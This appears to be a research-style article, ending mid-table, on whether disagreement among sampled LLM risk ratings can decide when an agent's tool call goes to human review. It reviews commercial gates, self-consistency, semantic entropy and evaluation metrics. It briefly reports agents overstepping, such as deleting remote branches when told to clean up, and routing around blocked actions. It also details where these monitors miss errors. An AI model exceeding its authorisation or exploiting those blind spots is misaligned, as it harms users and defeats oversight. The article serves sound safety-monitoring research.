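# Using disagreement among sampled risk ratings to decide when an AI agent's action needs human review

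## Risk ratings, spread and the decision to ask a human

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model writes out a proposed action, such as a shell command that deletes a folder, a payment to a supplier or an email to a customer. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next action. Some developers add another language model call before the program carries out the action, while it can still be stopped. The prompt for this call describes the action and its context and asks how likely or how serious harm would be. The answer is a risk rating. A rater is one model with one prompt, and a panel is a set of raters.

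A model that rates the same command five times may return "low" four times and "high" once, and two different models may disagree every time. Spread is the amount by which the ratings of one action differ. It is called within-model spread when the ratings come from one model and cross-model spread when they come from different models. The hope is that spread identifies the actions a person should review.

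### What a gate does with a rating

A gate is the software that turns a rating into a decision to allow the action, block it, or escalate it. Escalating means pausing the action until a person allows or stops it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a coding-agent toolkit that separates the rating from the decision. One component labels the risk of each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown. Another, the confirmation policy, determines whether the agent must wait for the user, so the same rating can lead to different outcomes under different policies.

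The large commercial gates rarely escalate to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks or allows each action that simpler rules have not already cleared. It checks shell commands and web requests but not file reads. The classifier is meant to block actions like one in the company's incident log, where an agent asked to "clean up old branches" set about deleting branches on the remote server. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries another way. The gate escalates to a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

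OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. A separate reviewing agent examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer route. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

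These gates can take into account the user's authorisation as well as the danger of an action. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. The Claude Code classifier's errors also tend to involve authorisation. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent.

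Both companies describe gates that act on a verdict without considering how much several verdicts differ. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a gate that would use both. It escalates a request if the risk score passes one threshold or the model's uncertainty passes another. Disagreement among several models, or among repeated samples from one, can serve as the measure of uncertainty. The paper's worked cases set the thresholds at 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. Isolating a compromised production database scores 9.5 and 0.75, so the gate sends the request to a person. Posting a daily count of sales leads scores 3.0 and 0.10, so it goes through. The numbers are illustrations, and there was no experiment. Neither case combines a low risk score with high uncertainty, where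 spread would change the decision.

### A rating scale for tool calls

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used a scale that combines likelihood with severity:

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain No Risk | Almost no chance of a harmful outcome | 3 |
| Possible Mild Risk | Small, often reversible harm, in rare circumstances | 2 |
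| Likely Mild Risk | Small, often reversible harm, in common circumstances | 1 |
| Possible Severe Risk | Major, often irreversible harm, in rare circumstances | 1 |
| Likely Severe Risk | Major, often irreversible harm, in common circumstances | 0 |

Deleting a file that the user can recover from the trash is mild. Losing more than $1,000, leaking confidential data or endangering someone is severe. A higher score means a safer action. "Likely Mild" and "Possible Severe" both score 1, so the scores show no spread when a panel is divided between those two labels.

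The scale applies to tool calls that an agent has already made in an emulated environment, and a call that failed to run normally counts as harmless. To check actions before execution, Tang and colleagues used a verifier that answers only yes or no to whether the proposed action carries risk. A GPT-4o agent with this verifier and a step that first summarises the situation behaved safely in 72.3% of test cases, compared with 53.6% for one that had only safety instructions in its prompt. They ran every model at temperature 0, which is meant to suppress variation, so their results don't measure spread.

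Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a finer scale, from 0 to 10, to grade past sessions for harm. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. A separate 0–10 scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

### Why the same prompt gives different ratings

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. If a rater gives "low" a probability of 70% and "high" 30%, about three calls in ten return "high". Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks that token, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly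 to server load, because the number of requests the server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how consistently models judge answers. Two OpenAI models each compared one pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two models disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions. The models were small and older, and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so these percentages should not be applied to a current model rating a shell command, although the same causes of variation probably apply.

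How much repeated ratings vary also depends on the type of judgment. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0 gave nearly stable marks on structured questions, but only about 10% of essay marks were identical across runs. A risk rating that combines context, consent and severity into one number looks more like an essay mark, though this is a guess.

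### Noise, or a sign of difficulty

One interpretation of spread is that it is measurement noise. On this view, the rater has an underlying rating that each call measures imperfectly, and the remedy is to average many calls or take a majority vote, as in self-consistency. There is good evidence for this interpretation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the model, came from the sampling temperature the researchers had chosen. Variance from that source has little to do with the essay being scored.

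Averaging recovers only the rater's own opinion. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability, but that majority may itself be wrong. According to the essay audit, replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

On the other reading, spread is a sign that this particular action is hard to judge. Yagubyan's data also give this some support. One model never varied on 8 of the 29 questions and the other never varied on 10, while each gave something other than its majority answer more than 20% of the time on 8 questions. The temperature was the same throughout, so something about the questions must have determined where the variation fell. The two readings are compatible, because settings largely determine the overall amount of spread and each item influences its share. A spread of, say, 0.5 therefore means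 nothing by itself, but comparing actions rated under identical settings may be informative.

If spread does carry information, averaging discards it. Suppose six raters score two actions on the 0–3 scale above. All six give the first action a 2. The second action is a command that overwrites a code branch. Four raters give it a 3 because they think the branch is the user's own, and two give it a 0 because they think it is shared. Both actions average 2, so a gate that allows everything averaging 2 or more would allow both, although two of the six raters expected severe harm from the second.

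OpenHands has a different way to avoid this. Its current version can merge the verdicts of several risk analyzers by keeping the worst one, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. A warning from a single analyzer therefore survives, even if it is a mistake, and the merged verdict is the same whether one analyzer or six rated the action "high".

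### Misjudged, dangerous or contested

"Hard to judge" is still vague, and high spread might indicate any of three different things.

An action is misjudged if its combined rating leads to the wrong decision, as judged against a trusted label. The gate may allow something harmful or block something harmless. An action is dangerous if carrying it out would cause harm or break a rule, whatever its rating. An action is contested if informed people disagree about it, so that no single label is correct.

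An action can be dangerous, misjudged or contested without being the other two. A command to wipe a production database is dangerous, but if every rater flags it and the gate blocks it, nobody has misjudged it and the spread is zero. A command that clears a temporary folder with an alarming name is safe, but it may be misjudged if the name scatters the ratings and the gate blocks it. An email that apologises to customers before the lawyers have read it may be contested because the head of support would send it and the general counsel would not, even though both understand the situation.

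People can agree on the relevant facts and still disagree on the verdict. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, all seven human judges agreed on which of two responses was more cautious and which was more direct, but they split 2 to 5 on which was better. Twenty-one language models split 8 to 13 on the same pair. A panel of models will not always reproduce human disagreement like this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the meaning of "harmful" varies across legitimate viewpoints, while a model applying the word must use one interpretation. If all the raters use the same interpretation, their ratings will have low spread even when the action is contested.

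### Uncertainty that more information would remove

The contested case reflects an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more information or a better model would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. Here, uncertainty would remain because people disagree about the risk.

A command that discards uncommitted code changes is a good example of ignorance. It destroys work only if there are such changes, and a rater without that information can only guess. Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the repository before such commands, but no similar lookup would settle the risk rating of the apology email.

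Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the distinction as a sum:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y; p)$$

Here *p* is the true division of opinion among people, *m* is the current best estimate of it, and *y* is one more person's label. *H* is entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is divided. The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. On the right, the first term is the expected disagreement among people, and the second is how much a new label is expected to reduce uncertainty about *p*. For example, an estimate of 50% "safe" and 50% "risky" has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. That bit is all disagreement if people are known to be evenly divided, and all ignorance if they are known to be unanimous but nobody knows which way. A gate that uses only the total cannot distinguish these cases.

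Lail tested the split on 500 simulated three-sided dice of known bias, which a model judged from written descriptions. As observed rolls came in, the ignorance term fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the disagreement term barely changed. Lail also tested the split on real human disagreement, using 3,113 sentence pairs that had each been labeled by 100 people. Sending items to experts in order of ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were ordered by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so ordering by ignorance has not yet shown much advantage over this simpler method on real data. Neither test involved agent actions.

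Lail's advice is to escalate when the judge lacks knowledge, not when experts disagree. That makes sense for someone buying labels, since another label will not settle a real dispute. It does not directly apply to a gate on an agent's actions, because a contested action may be exactly the one that a person with the authority to choose should see.

### Measuring whether spread helps

The AUROC of a signal such as spread is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher value of the signal than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. Suppose two misjudged actions have spreads of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correctly judged ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The misjudged action has the higher spread in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can also be computed for "dangerous" or "contested" actions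 instead of misjudged ones, and the results may be very different, so an AUROC for spread means little unless the reader knows which target it refers to.

Coverage is the share of actions that the gate decides without a person. If it escalates 20 of 100 actions, coverage is 80%. The figure depends on which actions are counted. In the Codex count above, 3 actions reached the user, so coverage is 99.97% if the denominator is all 10,000 actions, but 99.6% if it is the 720 that went to review.

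A risk-coverage curve joins coverage to error. ("Risk" here is the error rate among automatically decided cases, not the harm an action might do.) Sort 100 actions from least to most spread, decide the first ones automatically and escalate the rest:

| Decided automatically | Misjudged among them | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 80 | 4 | 80% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% |

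If spread carried no information, the error rate would stay near 10% at every coverage. We would expect a useful signal to produce a rise like the one here, from 2% to 10%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this relation to set a threshold. Its method uses human-labelled cases to look for an uncertainty cutoff that keeps the error rate among decided cases below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. Based on the table, a 5% limit would allow 80 actions to be decided automatically, but a sample of 100 is too small to guarantee that the error rate will hold for new actions.

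*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of panels that judge answers, found that errors also occur where the panel strongly agrees. A cutoff on spread escalates those errors last, after nearly everything else. The curve also shows the one misjudged action among the first 50 as a single error, whether it overwrites a scratch file or deletes the production database.

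## What self-consistency and semantic entropy measure

Using spread as a warning comes from research on question answering, where a model answers the same question several times and researchers check the answers against a key. Most later work builds on two methods from that research, self-consistency and semantic entropy. Neither was designed for risk ratings, so some of their assumptions may not hold there.

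### Self-consistency

By 2022 researchers had found that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They usually generated one output by choosing the most likely token at each step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled many outputs and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With the usual method, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

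Taking the most common of 40 sampled answers to each question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer. They suggested treating a low share as a sign of model uncertainty. The share later became a common confidence score, with nine matching answers out of ten giving a confidence of 0.9.

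Later results are less favourable. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on newer models the gains level off after a few samples, and that accuracy sometimes falls with more samples. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each and drew 64 samples per question. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

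Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness in that experiment. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed. Llama was barely better than guessing on this test, so the result mainly applies to raters working beyond their ability.

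### Semantic entropy

Voting works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers before measuring how much they vary. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A smaller language model checks this in both directions.
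3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question, *c* runs over the groups, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*. Kuhn and colleagues calculated this probability from the model's own token probabilities, which many commercial models do not reveal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that simply uses the share of samples in each group, and it worked about as well.

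Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings:

| Meaning | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra, and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings would also give 2.30, even if they all meant Canberra. The agreement share is 0.6. If the other four answers named four different cities, the share would stay at 0.6 but the entropy would rise to 1.23, because entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are divided.

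Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions from each of two sets and ten answers per question. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a trivia set, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

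Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with six models, five question sets and 400 test questions per set. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy does not help with a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

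How well it works depends a good deal on the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88 for four newer small models on TriviaQA. It also tests whether an entropy cutoff can hold the error rate to a chosen level, which is closer to what a gate has to do. For one model on biomedical questions, no cutoff brought the error rate to 15% or below without refusing nearly everything. A respectable AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a gate can reach a low error rate at a useful level of coverage.

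### Grouping the reasons behind a rating

Risk labels and scores don't need to be grouped by meaning, because two ratings of "high" already match exactly. A gate can directly compute the share of samples that agree or the entropy of the labels.

However, identical ratings can have different reasons behind them. Suppose an agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an outside accountant, and all ten sampled ratings are "medium". In five, the stated reason is that the sheet contains salaries; in three, that the address may be mistyped; and in two, that the user only asked for a draft. The entropy is 0 for the ratings but 1.03 for the reasons. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compared the scores that different language models gave to the same texts, found that agreement on a score can hide large differences in the justifications.

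Different reasons for a rating can be true at once, so the 1.03 does not measure uncertainty in the original sense. The sheet can contain salaries and also be going to the wrong address, whereas Canberra and Sydney cannot both be the capital. A rater that mentions one concern on one call and another on the next may be confident about both. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their method to biographies written by GPT-4, because a resampled sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. They solved it by extracting single claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and measuring the entropy of the answers to each question. A gate could similarly ask every rater the same specific questions, such as whether the sheet contains personal data and whether the user approved sending it. This seems more promising than grouping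 free-form reasons, though it is untested.

A model's reasons for its ratings may also vary more when an action is dangerous. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that models' explanations of essay scores varied more for low scores than for high ones. An essay can be bad in many ways, and there are probably many reasons to worry about a dangerous command, while the reasons for rating a harmless one "low" may all amount to "nothing is wrong".

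Reasons are harder to group by meaning than short answers. "This may leak customer emails to a vendor" implies "this may leak customer data", but not the reverse, so a strict entailment test puts them in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure, in which the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the answer. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as answers get longer, partly because it ignores how much the groups differ in meaning. They score the similarity of each pair of answers instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, and performs about as well as entailment. For risk ratings, sorting reasons into a fixed list of harm types might be simpler than using entailment or embeddings.

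Reasons also help in the opposite case, where raters notice the same thing but rate it differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, an OpenAI model scored a text 0.75 for political risk because it discussed tariffs, while a Qwen model mentioned the same discussion and scored the text 0.00. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models all noticed that a Thai bar-exam answer was missing a citation, but they placed it in three different mark bands, and the regulations did not settle which was right. The split verdicts in *JudgeProfile* fit this pattern. Pairs of models that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of judgments about separate attributes, compared with 91.9% for pairs that preferred the same response.

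When raters agree on what an action will do but label its risk differently, the disagreement comes from the rating scale. If six raters all write that a command will overwrite a shared branch, but their labels range from "low" to "high", more samples won't help much, and the developer should define the labels better.

### The assumption that errors scatter

Self-consistency depends on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a problem has one right answer and unlimited wrong ones.

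Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the part about errors. The test takes two wrong answers to the same question at random and asks how often they match. Althoubi used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and drew eight samples per question. The ranges below cover both sizes and all the question sets of each format:

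| Answer format | Wrong answers that match, reasoning off | Wrong answers that match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended maths | 10–38% | 19–59% |
| Four or ten fixed options | 59–65% | 74–77% |

If wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options, two of them would match 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. The actual rates are far higher, so wrong answers to the same question tend to concentrate on one option. Reasoning made these matches more frequent in all ten comparisons.

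A risk rating is much more like the second row than the first, because the rater picks from a short list. A yes/no verifier, like the one Tang and colleagues used, is the extreme case. It has only one possible wrong verdict, so any two errors match, and samples differ only when some are right and others are wrong. For such a rater, we have to replace the assumption that errors scatter with the assumption that the rater rarely gives the wrong verdict every time.

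Agreement can still be informative when errors cluster. With reasoning on, Althoubi found that agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on the main maths set and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other sets. Agreement was a much worse predictor when a weak model chose from a short list of options. For Gemma-3-12B on the graduate science questions that Bahuguna also used, the AUROC was 0.605. Althoubi estimates that about half of that model's correct answers were lucky guesses, and nothing in a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. A rater that guesses between "safe" and "risky" will be right by luck even more often, because it has only two options.

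The other half of the hypothesis, that correct answers converge, applies only when there is a correct answer. A contested action has no single correct rating, so the ratings may differ even if no rater has made a mistake, as with the bar-exam answer. I therefore expect the analogy with question answering to hold best for the factual parts of a risk judgment, such as whether a file has a backup, and less well for how bad its loss would be.

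### Grading rationales and human disagreement

The closest test of grouping reasons comes from school grading. In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) used 2,750 short student answers, each marked by two human graders. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six rationales of up to 30 words at temperature 1, then grouped them by mutual entailment. The researchers compared the entropy of the groups with the gap between the two human marks. This tests whether varied reasons indicate that a case is contested, but not whether they indicate that it was misjudged.

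The correlation between entropy and the graders' disagreement was weak, at 0.17, so entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Entropy detected large disagreements with an AUROC of 0.598. Average entropy rose with the size of the disagreement, from 0.42 for small ones to 0.58 for medium and 0.84 for large, but only 63 answers were in the last group. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English, and practically zero in science and English language arts.

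Iyer and colleagues also show how the measure fails on individual answers. For one answer about an experiment on plastics, GPT-4's rationale was always that the student had identified the stretchiest plastic but suggested no improvements. The entropy was zero, yet the human graders disagreed. For another answer, comparing koalas and pandas, the graders agreed perfectly but the entropy was 1.33. One rationale was that the student hadn't mentioned pythons, and another was that the student had described diets without contrasting them. Both criticisms can be fair at once, which is the same problem as with the accountant's spreadsheet.

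The study did not compare the entropy of the rationales with the spread of GPT-4's scores, so it does not show whether collecting rationales adds anything to collecting ratings. A developer would need to know that before adding the grouping step.

### Repeated runs of an agent

Mehta (2026) applied the idea to agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The questions require combining facts from several documents, and the agent could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. On average, ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

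Questions with at most two different sequences had an accuracy of 82–87%, compared with 41–65% for those with four or more. The AUROC for detecting a wrong majority answer ranged from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures use whichever measure of variation worked best for each model, so they are probably slightly too high. Hard questions also produce both more variation and more errors, which explains part of the relation between variation and accuracy. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relation remained for three models and disappeared for Claude.

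Mehta then compared two uses of three runs: taking the majority answer, or answering only when all three agree.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

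Voting hardly helped any of the models. Withholding answers when the samples disagreed helped three models considerably, but left around 40% or more of the questions unanswered. This is a reason to use spread to decide when to escalate rather than to improve the rating.

Gemini is the exception, with the best AUROC but almost no gain from the filter. This is probably because its AUROC came from counting sequences of actions, while the filter used only final answers, and its runs seem to have often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. The result gives some support for examining the reasons behind identical ratings, though it comes from one model on one set of questions.

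Self-consistency and semantic entropy measure how much an agent's actions vary across runs, whereas disagreement among risk ratings measures how much judgments of a single proposed action vary. If an agent issues the same destructive command in all ten runs, its actions show no variation, but the risk ratings of that command might still be sharply divided.

Repeated runs are also impractical as a gate on many actions. Mehta's agent only searched and read, so one run could not affect the next, but testing an agent's consistency by repeating a payment ten times would send the money ten times. A gate could instead sample the agent's next action several times without carrying any of them out. The closest result to that is discouraging, since agreement among runs up to the second action predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Ratings are more practical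 than repeated runs because a gate can collect any number of them before the agent acts.

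## Collecting repeated and cross-model ratings

Rating an action several times gives a developer more information than rating it once only if something differs between the calls. The developer chooses what differs, and that choice limits what they can infer from the spread of the ratings.

| What differs between calls | What spread can reveal | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | The rater is close to changing its verdict | The prompt, the model and the model's biases |
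| Wording or order of the prompt | The verdict depends on phrasing | The model and the meaning of the instructions |
| Perspective the rater is told to take | People in different roles might judge the action differently | The model, which has to imagine those people |
| The question, split into several | Which part of the judgment is in doubt | The model and the facts in the prompt |
| The model | Differences in training lead to different verdicts | The prompt, and any mistake the models share |

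None of these adds information about the action. A rater that can't see the state of the repository still has to guess whether a command will destroy uncommitted work, whatever the wording or the model.

### What to vary

Repeating an identical prompt shows how close a rater is to its own dividing line. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the run at temperature 0. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts where a separate run had scored the pair as a tie, but on only about 5% of those at the two strongest levels of preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. Over five passes on one set of answers, about 3% of verdicts changed, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.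 A rater that is wrong but far from its dividing line will show no spread, however often the gate repeats the call.

Rewording the prompt can expose some errors that repeated ratings miss. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read an agent's trajectory alongside a written safety policy and label it safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified as keeping its meaning. For three of the four small judges, moving the exceptions to the front changed 6% to 9% more verdicts than rerunning the original. In one case, a judge labelled an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe on every rerun, but safe when the exceptions came first.

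Rewording the policy can also make ratings disagree on clear-cut cases. Depending on the judge, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts came from meaning-preserving rewrites on such cases. For GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did, so this variation may become less informative as models improve.

The rewordings must also be equally strict. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. If a panel's prompts differ in strictness, its raters will disagree on many actions simply because they are following different rules. Asking for different perspectives or splitting the question also changes what the rater has to answer, so a gate shouldn't pool those results with plain repeats.

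Changing the model is the only option in the table that replaces the rater's knowledge and biases, though models with different names may still share some of them. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to find the first mistake in each of 57 coding-agent runs. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 gave the same answer on only 21 runs, but two models from the GPT-6 family did so on 52, so a panel containing both GPT-6 models would count nearly the same opinion twice.

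### How much ratings vary in practice

The evidence closest to a gate's risk ratings comes from *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to risk. Shang, Androna and colleagues cut off agent trajectories at a risky moment and had models write the next action. Judges then labelled how far the agent had recognised the risk, what type of action it had chosen, and whether the action was safe.

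To check consistency, the researchers ran three judges three times each at temperature 0 on 243 samples. Depending on the judge and the label, 86.6% to 98.8% of samples received the same verdict in all three runs. For the safe/unsafe label, the range was 94.0% to 98.8%, so each judge changed its verdict on one to five of 84 actions.

Different models disagreed far more, with a panel of five unanimous on only 38 of the 84 actions. That overstates the disagreement to expect at a gate, because the researchers deliberately included cases that divided the panel. However, the safety judges read a prepared explanation of the risk in each scenario. Raters at a gate would not have one, so they would probably be less consistent.

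Weng and colleagues found a similar gap on whole trajectories. Two runs of the same judge at temperature 0 gave different verdicts on 0.7% to 6.8% of items, while two different judges disagreed on 12% to 37%.

Judges comparing answers can be much noisier. In Yorke's default setup, 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each and found rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models come from one vendor and ran on one cloud platform, so a developer has to measure each rater's noise rather than infer it from a related model.

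Numerical scores are noisy too. Yagubyan had two models score each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores was noise between repeated scores of the same answer. That share is high partly because the answers were all good, with average scores above 9, so they differed little in quality. Risk ratings of a mixture of file reads and database deletions should have a smaller share of noise, even if the rater is just as inconsistent on any one action.

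### Separating model differences from noise

Some of the disagreement between models is within-model noise. Shen and colleagues had each model repeat its search for the first mistake three times on each of 20 trajectories. GPT-6 Astra gave identical answers on 19 trajectories, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, GPT-5.5 on 6 and o3 on 5. A model that rarely repeats its own answer can't often match another model's. This noise is worse than it would be for a risk rating, since the answer can be any step in a long trajectory.

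For a two-way label, it is possible to separate the noise exactly. Suppose rater A calls an action risky with probability *p* and rater B with probability *q*. Two calls to A differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two calls to B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One call to each differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two within-model rates from the cross-model rate leaves

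$$(p - q)^2$$

If two raters each flag an action 50% of the time, they disagree on half of all paired calls. Each rater also disagrees with itself half the time, so subtracting that self-disagreement leaves no difference between them. If A flags the action 10% of the time and B flags it 90% of the time, they disagree 82% of the time. Each disagrees with itself 18% of the time, which leaves a real difference of 64 percentage points.

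Yorke similarly subtracted the variation between runs of the same model from the disagreement between models. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes, but rerunning GPT-4.1 changed about 19%, so only about half of the apparent disagreement was due to the change of model.

A gate needs at least two ratings from each model to make this correction. Two ratings are far too few to estimate *p* or *q* for a single action, so the correction is more useful for comparing raters over several hundred past actions. A developer can use it to check whether a second model adds anything that rating again with the first would not.

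### Temperature, and raters that repeat themselves

At temperature 0, a rater that gives "safe" a probability of 51% outputs the same label as one that gives it 99%. Small numerical differences remain between runs, but they can change a label directly only when two labels are almost tied.

Written reasoning can amplify those differences, because one changed word early on can lead to a different conclusion. This probably explains part of a large gap in Yorke's results. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. The label-only prompts also dropped some other instructions, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap. They also made the judge less decisive, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

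When a model gives nearly the same ratings on every run, a review gate has little within-model spread to use. In the *AURA-Eval* test, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the human reference label on 19 of the 84 safety judgments, but it changed its verdict on only one action across three runs. At least 18 of the 19 errors therefore had no within-model spread, and no formula could have detected them from those ratings.

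Leaving sampling on also makes it possible to take a majority vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three openly available models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
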